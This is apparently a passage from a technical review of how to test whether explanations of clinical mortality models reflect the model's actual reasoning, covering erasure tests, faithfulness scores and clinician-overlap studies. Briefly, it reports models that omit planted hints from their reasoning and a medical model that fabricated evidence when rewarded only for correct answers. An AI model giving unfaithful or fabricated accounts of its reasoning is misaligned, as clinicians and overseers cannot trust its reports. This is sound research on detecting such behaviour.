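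$$\text{risk of death} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{death}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{death}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{survival}}}}$$

On MIMIC-III, TRIAGE reached an AUROC of 0.867, with an average gap of 0.032 between predicted and observed risk. The gap was still 0.214 after the model had learned to write rationales for both sides, and most of the improvement came from a second stage of training that rewarded better risk estimates.

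The researchers then tested whether the estimates depended on the evidence in the rationales, using 1,000 patients from another intensive care dataset:

1. They randomly chose some of the sentences in the rationale for the predicted outcome.
2. GPT-5.1 located the measurements that those sentences cited.
3. They erased these measurements and ran TRIAGE again.
4. For comparison, they erased the same number of measurements at random.

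Random erasure hardly changed how well the new predictions agreed with the originals. Erasing cited evidence reduced agreement steadily, and when the researchers erased all of it, agreement fell below chance. This makes sense if the cited values matter, because when TRIAGE has predicted death, erasing them removes the evidence for death but leaves the evidence for survival, so the prediction may reverse.

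This is better evidence of faithfulness than a matching quotation, and the random comparison addresses a weakness in Afolabi and colleagues' design. But randomly chosen measurements are a weak baseline. Rationales tend to cite abnormal values, and erasing those would change almost any accurate mortality model's prediction more than erasing a few routine readings. Erasing measurements chosen by an experienced nurse who had never seen TRIAGE's output might have had a similar effect. A harder test would erase equally abnormal values that the rationale left out. If erasing them changed the prediction as much, the rationale would be incomplete.

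Jang and colleagues also erased the evidence for half of the sentences and had TRIAGE write a new rationale. GPT-5.1 rated each original sentence from 1 (retained in the new rationale) to 5 (absent). Sentences that had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. Only 1.3% of rationales cited a feature or value that wasn't in the record. The text therefore follows the data closely, but it doesn't show how the model weighed the arguments for survival and death. TRIAGE can write sensible arguments for both outcomes whether a patient's risk of death is 10% or 60%.

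The paper's case studies are less convincing as evidence of faithfulness. For one survivor, TRIAGE treated a perfect consciousness score as a good sign. For a different model, an explanation that GPT-5.1 wrote from integrated gradients described the same score as raising the risk of death. TRIAGE's explanation is certainly more sensible, but if the other model did treat full consciousness as a danger sign, the strange explanation was faithful, and a hospital would need to know about the problem before using that model.

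### What makes written reasons more faithful

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested changes that a developer can make without designing a new model. They used a measure from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025). The measure identifies the main concepts in a question, such as a symptom or the patient's age, and changes or removes each one. It then compares each concept's effect on the answer with its importance in the explanation. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means the explanation emphasizes the wrong concepts.

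The table shows scores on medical licensing questions. Instruction tuning is extra training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | LLaMA 70B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the answer, no examples | 0.169 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| Ten worked examples in the prompt | 0.206 | 0.153 | 0.282 |
| Answer first, then an explanation | 0.063 | 0.145 | 0.418 |
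| Key facts hidden until the model requests them | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.253 |
| No examples or instruction tuning | – | 0.084 | 0.019 |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that examples and prompts strongly affect faithfulness, and that instruction tuning improves it. The result for tuning is the most consistent, since both LLaMA models scored higher with it. But each score is based on only 20 questions, and the uncertainty is large. For LLaMA 8B, the 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.585 with tuning and from −0.269 to 0.312 without it. They also suggest that tuned models may score higher partly because they follow instructions more consistently. Explaining after answering gave the lowest score for GPT-4.1-mini and the highest for LLaMA 8B, so a hospital would have to test its own model and prompt.

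The advice to check faithfulness separately from accuracy is easier to accept. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of the questions correctly with the standard prompt and LLaMA 8B only 44%, yet GPT-4.1-mini had the lower faithfulness score. A high exam score therefore doesn't guarantee faithful reasons, though three models are too few to prove that better models give less faithful reasons.

Hiding facts until the model requests them didn't clearly raise the scores, but a fact that stays hidden can't directly influence the final answer, whatever the explanation contains. Miok and colleagues' length-of-stay model limits the possible reasons in much the same way, because it was trained only on key phrases.

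Training models to reason at length may also help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested models on general exam questions containing misleading cues, and found that reasoning models mentioned the cues much more reliably than other models did. This advantage may not extend to every model or kind of hint. Afolabi and colleagues tested three models marketed for advanced reasoning, and two almost never mentioned the planted hints.

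Developers can also reward faithfulness during training, alongside correct answers. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives part of one model's reasoning to other models and checks whether they reach the same conclusion. Training for this alone made answers less accurate, so the researchers trained for correct answers at the same time. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), rewarding only correct answers led a medical model to abandon evidence-based reasoning, while adding a reward for faithfulness cut fabrication to 4.7%. Less fabrication means that more of the cited evidence is real, but, as with quotations, it doesn't establish whether that evidence determined the answer.

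### Logging the evidence instead

Another approach is to record the model's inputs and how its estimate changed, without asking it for reasons. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent called Decision2Care, which retrieves one part of a patient's record at a time, such as imaging reports, laboratory values or vital signs. For each question, such as which record to read next, the underlying model gives a probability for every available option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system logs the question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule it applied.

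For a woman of about 61 with a brain hemorrhage, the agent's predicted probability of death within 30 days was 0.55 from the diagnosis alone. It rose to 0.79 after the agent read a CT report describing bleeding in several places and developing herniation. For a man of about 52 with the same diagnosis, the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.08 after the agent read that he was oriented and obeying commands. The woman died and the man survived. Across 8,565 emergency cases from MIMIC, the agent's predictions of death within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.871.

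Every probability in such a log is a real output of the model for a known input, while a rationale written afterward is new text that may not match the earlier calculation. Unlike highlights and rationales, the log also shows which records can't have influenced the estimate because the agent never retrieved them. In 72 cases that three intensive care clinicians also assessed, the agent had read about half of the available records.

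Reviewers can remove a record and run the agent again, which takes seconds. Bao and colleagues did this for diagnosis and found that removing two enzyme tests, lipase and amylase, lowered accuracy in pancreatitis by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of information made no difference. The agent made four confident but wrong diagnoses, and in each case they traced the error to a single imaging report. Without that report, the agent diagnosed three of the four cases correctly.

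The changes in a log depend on the order in which the agent reads the records, because a finding that appears in two records may count only the first time. For the two patients with brain hemorrhages, none of the 8 or 9 records that followed changed the estimate by more than 0.05, but some might have changed it more if the agent had read them first. Unlike Shapley values, the log reflects only one order. The log also gives only one change for each report, so it shows that the estimate rose by 0.24 after the woman's CT report but not which phrase was responsible. Finding that phrase would still require deleting text or computing gradients.

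## Testing whether a highlight reflects the model

Developers treat a highlight as a claim about how the risk model would respond to a different note, and they test it by changing the note and running the model again. They do this because no one has a list of a large model's true reasons to check the highlight against. The erasure tests of written reasons worked the same way. The tests for highlights have standard formulas, but those formulas can give conflicting results for the same highlight.

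### Four scores for one note

An invented model estimates a 0.60 risk of death from a nursing note. The display highlights "unresponsive", with an attribution of 0.20, and "intubated", with 0.10. Editing the note gives these estimates:

| Version of the note | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 |
| Without "unresponsive" | 0.40 |
| Without "intubated" | 0.50 |
| Without either word | 0.25 |
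| Only the two words | 0.55 |

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two widely used scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the tester removes the highlighted text r from the note x. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted text remains.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

This highlight has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. Both are good results, because a highlight should score high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency.

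Infidelity also tests the size of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that actually occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input. If the changes are deletions, the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' attributions. For the three deletions in the table, the predicted falls are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and the actual falls are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.35. Only the last prediction is off, so the infidelity is 0.05² ÷ 3, or about 0.0008. Swapping the two attributions would raise the infidelity ninefold, to 0.0075. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would stay the same, because the display would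 still highlight the same two words.

The fourth score, local Lipschitz, comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It measures how much the explanation changes when the note barely changes:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Suppose replacing "daughter" with "son" moves the note by 0.1 in the model's numerical representation, and the two attributions change by 0.03 and 0.04, to 0.17 and 0.14. The explanation has moved by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the ratio of its movement to the note's is 0.5. The score is the largest such ratio among the similar notes tested. An explanation with a low score is stable but can still be wrong. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes does best on tests of this kind, so giving every patient's note the same attributions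 would produce the best possible score, 0.

### Adapting the scores to mortality

DeYoung and colleagues' formulas use the probability of whichever outcome the model predicts. For a patient with a 34% predicted risk of death, that is the 66% probability of survival. Deleting "difficult to rouse" from the note would raise this probability, so correctly highlighting that danger sign would give a negative comprehensiveness score. Developers of a mortality display should therefore always use the risk of death in the formulas.

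When a display uses two colors, the developer has to remove each color separately. If the effects of the red and blue passages nearly cancel out, removing both barely changes the estimate, which makes a faithful highlight look useless.

The amount of text removed also affects the result. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. In a 400-word note, that means removing roughly 4 to 200 words. A good average doesn't guarantee that the model relied on the ten words a clinician sees, so developers should also test the highlight exactly as displayed.

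Any score should also be compared with the score for randomly chosen words, because deleting any words can change a prediction. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. Scores depend heavily on the model too. On reports of clinical trials, they measured a comprehensiveness of 0.006 for LIME with a recurrent network, while *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* reports 0.476 with the language model BERT. The two studies' settings also differed, but a gap this large shows that a score means little outside its own experiment.

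Plausibility and faithfulness also diverged widely on the trial reports. Attention weights matched human-marked evidence much better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is perfect). Yet removing the words with the largest attention weights barely affected the predictions (−0.002), much like removing random words (−0.001). The model was poor at the task, so this is an extreme case.

### A mortality model with known reasons

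A few models are simple enough that the exact reasons for their predictions are known. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) used two such models to check explanations of mortality predictions. The task was to predict death in hospital from simulated admission notes made from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Their *Supplemental Material for IMLH 2021 Submission* reports 33,989 training notes and 9,829 test notes, averaging 397 words. About 10.5% of the patients died.

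The first transparent model was a logistic regression. It gives each word a number that rises with how often the word appears in the note and falls with how common the word is across all notes. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so anyone can calculate exactly what each word contributed. The second was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each word, adds up the curves' values, and can include the effects of pairs of words. Naylor and colleagues also tried several methods that produce short lists of rules or small decision trees. Three of these couldn't finish in a reasonable time on so many words, and a fourth did barely better than guessing.

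For one note, Kernel SHAP-style Shapley estimates reproduced the logistic regression's exact list of most important words, except that they included "coumadin", a blood thinner, instead of the token that stood for any number. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons", a shortened form of "unresponsive", with the exact list. The pattern was similar for the EBM, although the Shapley estimates couldn't represent its word pairs.

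This is good evidence against LIME as they used it, but weaker evidence for Shapley values. In a model that adds up its inputs, a word's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by how far its input is from the average, so a close match is almost guaranteed. That could also explain the missing number token, since nearly every admission note contains numbers and a typical note would be close to the average. A large language model doesn't add up its words this way, and its exact reasons aren't available for comparison.

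Naylor and colleagues then calculated infidelity on 100 notes and local Lipschitz on 35. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Explanation | AUROC | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Exact | 0.811 | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| | Shapley | | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| | LIME | | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| EBM | Exact | 0.765 | 0.00359 | 2.10 |
| | Shapley | | 0.00333 | 0.40 |
| | LIME | | 0.00348 | 0.67 |
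| Random forest | Shapley | 0.793 | 0.00061 | 0.11 |
| BigBird | Integrated gradients | 0.836 | 0.03436 | 21.50 |
| | Simple gradients | | 0.06426 | 32.83 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and BigBird is a language model for long documents. The exact explanation of the logistic regression scored worse on infidelity than the Shapley explanation, and the exact explanation of the EBM scored worst of the three tested for that model. The exact explanation also ranked last for both models on local Lipschitz.

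### Why the exact explanation lost

An approximation can't be more faithful than the exact explanation, so the test must be flawed. Naylor and colleagues called the infidelity result counterintuitive and suggested looking for better ways to apply the measure to text.

A likely cause is the kind of change made to the input during testing. Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. Deleting one feature at a time favors the scores from one-at-a-time deletion, a particular mixture of larger deletions favors Shapley values, and tiny changes favor gradients. Naylor and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the words, rather than deleting words.

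Infidelity computed with noise tests how fast the predicted risk changes as a word's input value changes, whereas the exact explanation gives the word's total contribution to the log-odds of death. Suppose "intubated" has a value of 0.05 and a weight of 8, so it contributes 0.4 to the log-odds. If the predicted risk is 10%, raising the word's value by 0.01 raises the risk by about 0.0072. Infidelity multiplies the attribution by 0.01, so the exact explanation's 0.4 gives a predicted rise of only 0.004. An attribution of 0.72 would give the correct rise, even though 0.72 is not the word's contribution to the log-odds or the risk. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing these two kinds of explanation separately.

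Noise may also give a nonzero count to words that aren't in the note. The exact explanation correctly gives those words an attribution of zero, but the noise still changes the model's output, so the explanation scores worse. No real note corresponds to the altered input, since a word can't appear a negative number of times.

The values 0.00192 and 0.00184 also differ by only about 4%, and the paper gives no margin of error. Scoring a random or all-zero explanation would have shown whether either value was good.

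The exact explanation may have a poor local Lipschitz score simply because of its units. If its attributions are in log-odds and the others are in probabilities, its attributions are larger, and so are their changes. Multiplying every attribution by 10 would multiply the score by 10 without changing which words the display highlights.

Naylor and colleagues created similar notes by giving each word a 10% chance of being replaced by one of its 10 nearest neighbors in a numerical map of word meanings. This adds a further problem, because such maps often place opposites close together. "Hypotensive" could become "hypertensive", and a faithful explanation should change when that happens.

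Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself isn't, and suggest that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced the output, including erratic influences, while someone trying to learn about the disease may want only the stable ones. A clinician deciding whether to trust one estimate is closer to the first case, so steadier highlights could hide erratic influences she needs to know about.

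### Why scores for different models don't compare

Naylor and colleagues hoped that hospitals could weigh a model's accuracy against the quality of its explanations. In their results, BigBird predicts slightly better than the logistic regression. But its explanations, computed with integrated gradients, look about 19 times worse on infidelity and more than 50 times worse on local Lipschitz than the logistic regression's, computed with Shapley values.

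Those ratios mean little because the researchers added noise to BigBird's embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent its tokens, but to only one number per word for the other models. The distances in local Lipschitz also have different units for the two kinds of input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of their measure is ideal in general, and they use it to compare explanation methods.

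A model can also score well because its output barely changes during the test. A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so a little noise may leave a random forest's estimate almost unchanged. Small attributions would then accurately predict how little the estimate changes. A model that gave every patient a 10% risk would be useless on the ward, but attributions of zero would give it a perfect infidelity score.

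The AUROCs are a better reason to choose the simpler model than these scores are. The logistic regression's AUROC was only 0.025 below BigBird's, and a hospital using the regression could show the exact contribution of every word. The gap may be wider with newer language models, but a developer can check by training a logistic regression on the same notes.

### Notes unlike the training data

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same weakness as attributions computed by deletion. The estimate may fall partly because the remaining text is unusual.

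*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* proposes training the model on incomplete texts. Each training batch contains two copies of each text, one whole and one missing a random 50% to 95% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six general datasets, but it lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 47.6 to 34.0 points on the clinical trial reports and from 52.0 to 36.3 on questions about encyclopedia passages. The researchers argue that developers shouldn't prefer the ordinary model for its higher comprehensiveness, because random details of its training can influence how it handles incomplete text.

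They also tested how easy it is to get a good score by searching for one. A simple program tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency. With the same budget of about 1,000 model runs, it beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. A developer who chooses highlights this way can't use the same score as independent evidence that the highlights are faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) makes the training remedy a requirement. It counts an attribution as faithful only if the attribution predicts the effects of changes to the text and the model's training covered those kinds of changes. The requirement is sensible, but a hospital can't retrain a commercial model that it can't inspect.

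Another fix is to weaken words instead of deleting them. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding according to the token's importance. They consider these more accurate than removing words completely. However, real notes never contain half-blanked words either.

A third approach, called ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on data with these gaps, so its accuracy doesn't fall merely because the input is unlike its training data. But ROAR can only assess a large set of explanations together, so it can't test one patient's highlight. It also tests the new model instead of the original, which may have relied on "unresponsive" even if the new model predicts death just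 as well without that word.

### Repeated findings can hide what matters

In the earlier note, either of the two mentions of "unresponsive" is enough to keep the estimated risk at 0.60. Suppose a display highlights only the first mention. Removing it doesn't change the estimate, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score a meaningless highlight would get. Keeping only that mention leaves the estimate at 0.60, so sufficiency is also 0, which is a perfect score. The results conflict, but both are reasonable because the highlighted mention is enough to produce the estimate and the other mention can replace it.

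Several different danger signs can have the same effect as copies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example from a short description of an acute stroke. The model's output was so close to its limit that deleting any single word changed it by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. Methods that removed words in groups ranked the three main signs of stroke first.

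The group method that most clearly did this measured changes in log-odds, which make differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 easier to see. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09. Developers can also measure comprehensiveness in log-odds and remove all copies of a finding together. Neither change identifies in advance which passages can substitute for one another.

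### When the tests disagree

The conflict over the two mentions isn't a rare accident. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four features and three explanations of the same prediction, each of which highlights two features. Rescaled to probabilities, their results are:

| Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
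|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are a poor choice as a pair, so it scores worst on the other two tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement won't remove such conflicts, because a highlight could mean either that the prediction depends on the marked text or that the marked text is enough to support the prediction. Developers therefore have to choose a test that fits how people will use the explanation.

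A clinician who knows that "metastatic" is out of date would find it useful to know whether the estimate falls without the word, which is what comprehensiveness measures. A developer looking for shortcuts might want to know whether the unmarked text alone still produces a high estimate. Deleting the highlighted words tests this too, but the developer would look at the remaining estimate instead of the size of the fall.

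Some tests are also easier for certain methods to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one measure of faithfulness checks only completeness (whether the attributions add up to the right total), which integrated gradients and similar methods pass automatically. If someone moved half of the credit from "unresponsive" to "daughter", the total would stay the same and the attributions would still pass.

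### When the methods disagree

When there is no correct answer to check against, people may trust a highlight because several methods produce it. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested how often methods agree. They compared how five attribution methods and attention ranked the tokens in film reviews and sentence pairs, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

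For DistilBERT, a small language model, the average τ between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29 across five datasets. Between LIME and DeepLIFT, it ranged from almost 0 to 0.15. Only closely related methods agreed substantially. The average τ was 0.39 to 0.55 between integrated gradients and a Shapley estimate built on it, and 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and its Shapley version. Related methods can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

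These figures may exaggerate how different the highlights would look. Kendall's τ counts every token, including the many unimportant ones whose order is close to arbitrary, so two methods could agree on the five strongest words and still have a low τ. But for the single mortality note in Naylor and colleagues' study, LIME's top words also differed from those of the exact explanation, with only two in common.

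Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other explanation methods, since none of them is an established standard. They suggest having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

### The 2026 comparison on clinical predictions

The most recent broad comparison on clinical predictions is *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, from March 2026. It tested six methods on three MIMIC-IV tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers trained three models for each task and explained about 1,000 randomly selected samples. They combined the two removal tests into one score, comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), and included random highlights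 for comparison.

| Method | Beat random highlights | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention, which the guide calls Chefer after its inventor, works only on models with attention, so it was tested on six combinations instead of nine. Weighting attention by gradients addresses a major weakness of displaying raw attention weights. The method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. It did poorly on only one combination, a length-of-stay model with less than half the accuracy of the other two.

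GIM is a recent method designed for large language models. It adjusts for self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part changes and so hide that part's importance. The guide suggests that self-repair may also explain why DeepLIFT did worse than random highlights three times, each time on a model with attention.

Losing to random highlights is a serious failure, but the table warrants some caution. It counts wins without showing their size. LIME used 200 samples per explanation instead of the default 5,000 for text, which may have hurt its results. The removal tests also have the weaknesses described above, and the guide doesn't report training its models on incomplete records.

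The models in the clinical comparison used diagnosis codes and laboratory results instead of notes, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data. Results on text support that warning. LIME did worse than integrated gradients in all nine clinical combinations, but in the main results of the 2021 study that proposed training on incomplete texts, it had much higher comprehensiveness on all five datasets. Dhaini and colleagues found that DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores on film reviews, although it was among the least reliable methods in the clinical comparison. Developers of a mortality model for notes therefore can't safely choose a method from any of these rankings. They would have to run the tests on their own model and include random highlights for comparison.

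## Whether clinicians find the highlights sensible

To measure plausibility, meaning whether highlights make medical sense, researchers either calculate how much the highlights overlap with passages a clinician marked as important, or ask clinicians to rate the highlights. DeYoung and colleagues warn that neither method establishes whether the model relied on the highlighted text. Removal tests instead compare a highlight with the model's behavior, so they don't require a clinician.

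### Comparing highlights with a clinician's marks

In the earlier nursing note about a woman with pneumonia, the display marked nine words: "difficult to rouse", "worsening opacification", "family meeting", "NSR" and "weaned". Suppose a clinician marks eight: "pneumonia", "difficult to rouse", "worsening opacification" and "norepinephrine weaned". Six words are in both sets. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the clinician also marked, here 6/9 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the clinician's words that the display highlighted, 6/8 or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

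$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.71$$

Now suppose the clinician makes the same judgments but marks whole sentences. The four sentences contain 20 words, so recall falls to 6/20 and the F1 score to 0.41, although the model, the highlights and the clinician's opinion haven't changed.

Clinicians differ in how they mark evidence. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three physicians with 15 to 32 years of experience marked the evidence for diagnosis codes. One tended to mark sentences and the other two keywords, and their average Jaccard overlap was only 0.28, equivalent to an F1 score of about 0.44. On non-clinical texts, DeYoung and colleagues found much better agreement between people, with F1 scores from 0.62 to 0.87. A highlight's score therefore means little unless we know how well two clinicians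 agree on the same notes.

DeYoung and colleagues also propose more forgiving measures. One counts a highlighted passage as a match if the words it shares with a marked passage make up more than half of all the words in the two. Another summarizes precision and recall across all highlighting cutoffs, so the result doesn't depend on which cutoff the developer chose.

None of these measures accounts for direction. If a clinician marks "no melena" as reassuring and the display highlights "melena" as a danger sign, the shared word still counts as agreement.

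### Two hundred patients and one medical student

Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, measured overlap for mortality predictions. They predicted death from the first 48 hours of data on MIMIC-III patients who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. A language model reached an AUROC of 0.80 with nursing notes and 0.74 with admission notes. Models that also used vital signs and other structured data reached up to 0.83. The researchers scored the words with two refinements of attention weights.

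They then selected 200 patients for whom the text seemed to have changed the estimate, regardless of whether the prediction was right. For 100 of them, the combined model predicted a higher risk than a model without text, and for the other 100 it predicted a lower risk. A final-year medical student marked the passages that supported a prediction of death or survival.

The researchers measured agreement with a lenient F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words even when the passages don't match exactly.

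| Model | Precision | Recall | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes only | 0.141 | 0.204 | 0.166 |
| Admission notes only | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Nursing notes and structured data | 0.102 | 0.159 | 0.124 |
| Admission notes and structured data | 0.110 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

With nursing notes alone, the student had marked only about one in seven of the highlighted words, and the highlights included about a fifth of the words the student marked. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that the combined models agreed less with the student, but their figures show this only for nursing notes. With admission notes, the combined model agreed more.

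The paper doesn't compare these scores with those of random highlights. If the student had marked 14% of the text, highlighting words at random would have matched the nursing-note model's precision.

However, the model did rely on the words. The researchers masked the highest-scoring words in each note and measured the AUROC again, then did the same with random words.

| Words masked | AUROC, highest-scoring words | AUROC, random words |
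|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.734 | 0.799 |

Masking 15 random words had almost no effect, while masking the 15 highest-scoring words lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73. (The paper attributes this test to the admission-note model, but 0.80 is the nursing-note model's AUROC, so it is unclear which notes the researchers used.) The test shows that the scores identified words that affected the predictions, even though the student would have chosen mostly different ones. But the result is an average over many patients, so it can't show that every highlight was faithful.

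### Which side is at fault?

Some differences between the student's marks and the highlights are only stylistic. The student usually marked a few longer passages, while the highlights were scattered across the note. When a note mentioned a serious condition several times, the student often marked it once and the display highlighted several mentions. If a display highlights "cirrhosis" four times and the student marks it once, precision for that finding is 25%, although both marked the same disease.

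Other differences probably reflect weaknesses in the model. The highlights included the word "patient" and times of day, but never measurements in the text, some of which the student marked. They also included "melena" where the student had marked "no melena", and favored long-standing conditions over acute ones such as active bleeding. Ravichandran and colleagues think the low agreement is likely due to the model's difficulty with negation and with separating acute from existing illness.

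That explanation is plausible, but the overlap score can't confirm it. The highlights could also misrepresent what the model relied on, or the student could have missed useful evidence. Only one person marked the notes, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed. The student also estimated each patient's chance of survival, but the paper doesn't report how accurate those estimates were. If the model predicted death better than the student, the student's marks would be a questionable standard for judging the highlights.

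Masking the student's passages would help separate these possibilities. If this lowered the AUROC more than masking the same number of highlighted words, the highlights would have missed text that the model used. If it had little effect, the model was relying on other evidence.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, ran both kinds of test on models that assign diagnosis codes. Medical professionals marked the evidence in 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The 200 words that each model gave the most attention in a summary overlapped very little with these marks, with F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.09 even when matches counted regardless of where the word appeared. Yet these words were nearly enough for one of the models. When it was given only its own top 200 words, which made up 11% to 16% of the text, it lost just 10% of its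 precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set.

The best overlap in that study, 0.37, came from passages selected by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model. The researchers gave it a diagnosis code and asked for supporting text. A developer who chose explanations by overlap alone would have picked these passages, even though Gemini had no part in the coding models' predictions and its selections therefore can't show how those models worked.

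Overlap also depends on the task. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports that models for classifying pathology reports highlighted up to 60% of the words that clinicians had marked as evidence. That figure resembles recall, which rises as a display highlights more text. Pathology reports also tend to name the disease the model has to identify, which makes it easier to agree on the evidence.

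An odd explanation can also be informative. Ravichandran and colleagues found that removing height and weight from their structured-data model lowered its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78. Their medical expert said neither affects the risk of death. Both were also often missing from the records, so the software had filled in default values. The researchers suggest that changes in weight might reflect a patient's fluid balance. Whatever the reason for the drop, a faithful explanation has to include height and weight, and clinicians would probably rate it as less sensible because of that.

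### What ratings can and can't measure

Ratings avoid the problem of marking styles because clinicians only have to judge a highlight, not reproduce it. But clinicians also disagree in their ratings. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), five pairs of clinicians rated explanations of a model that used structured data to predict whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Both members of a pair rated the same cases, but no pair's agreement reached 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and treats 0.4 as moderate. A different panel could therefore have reached different conclusions.

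Software can't easily replace clinicians as raters. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes a classifier trained on one clinician's ratings of 14-token snippets about diagnosis codes. It predicted the clinician's rating correctly only 67.2% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for this uncertainty, the differences between explanation methods became much smaller.

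Seeing an explanation can also change what a clinician considers sensible. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians studied patients at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They ranked the five most important measurements before seeing any explanation, and could change the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed 0.68 positions each time. The effect is small, but it is a reason to have clinicians mark a note before they see the highlights.

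A careful rating study also hides which method produced each passage and includes some chosen at random, as Stremmel and colleagues did in their blind review of diagnosis codes.

### Four explanations of one mortality model

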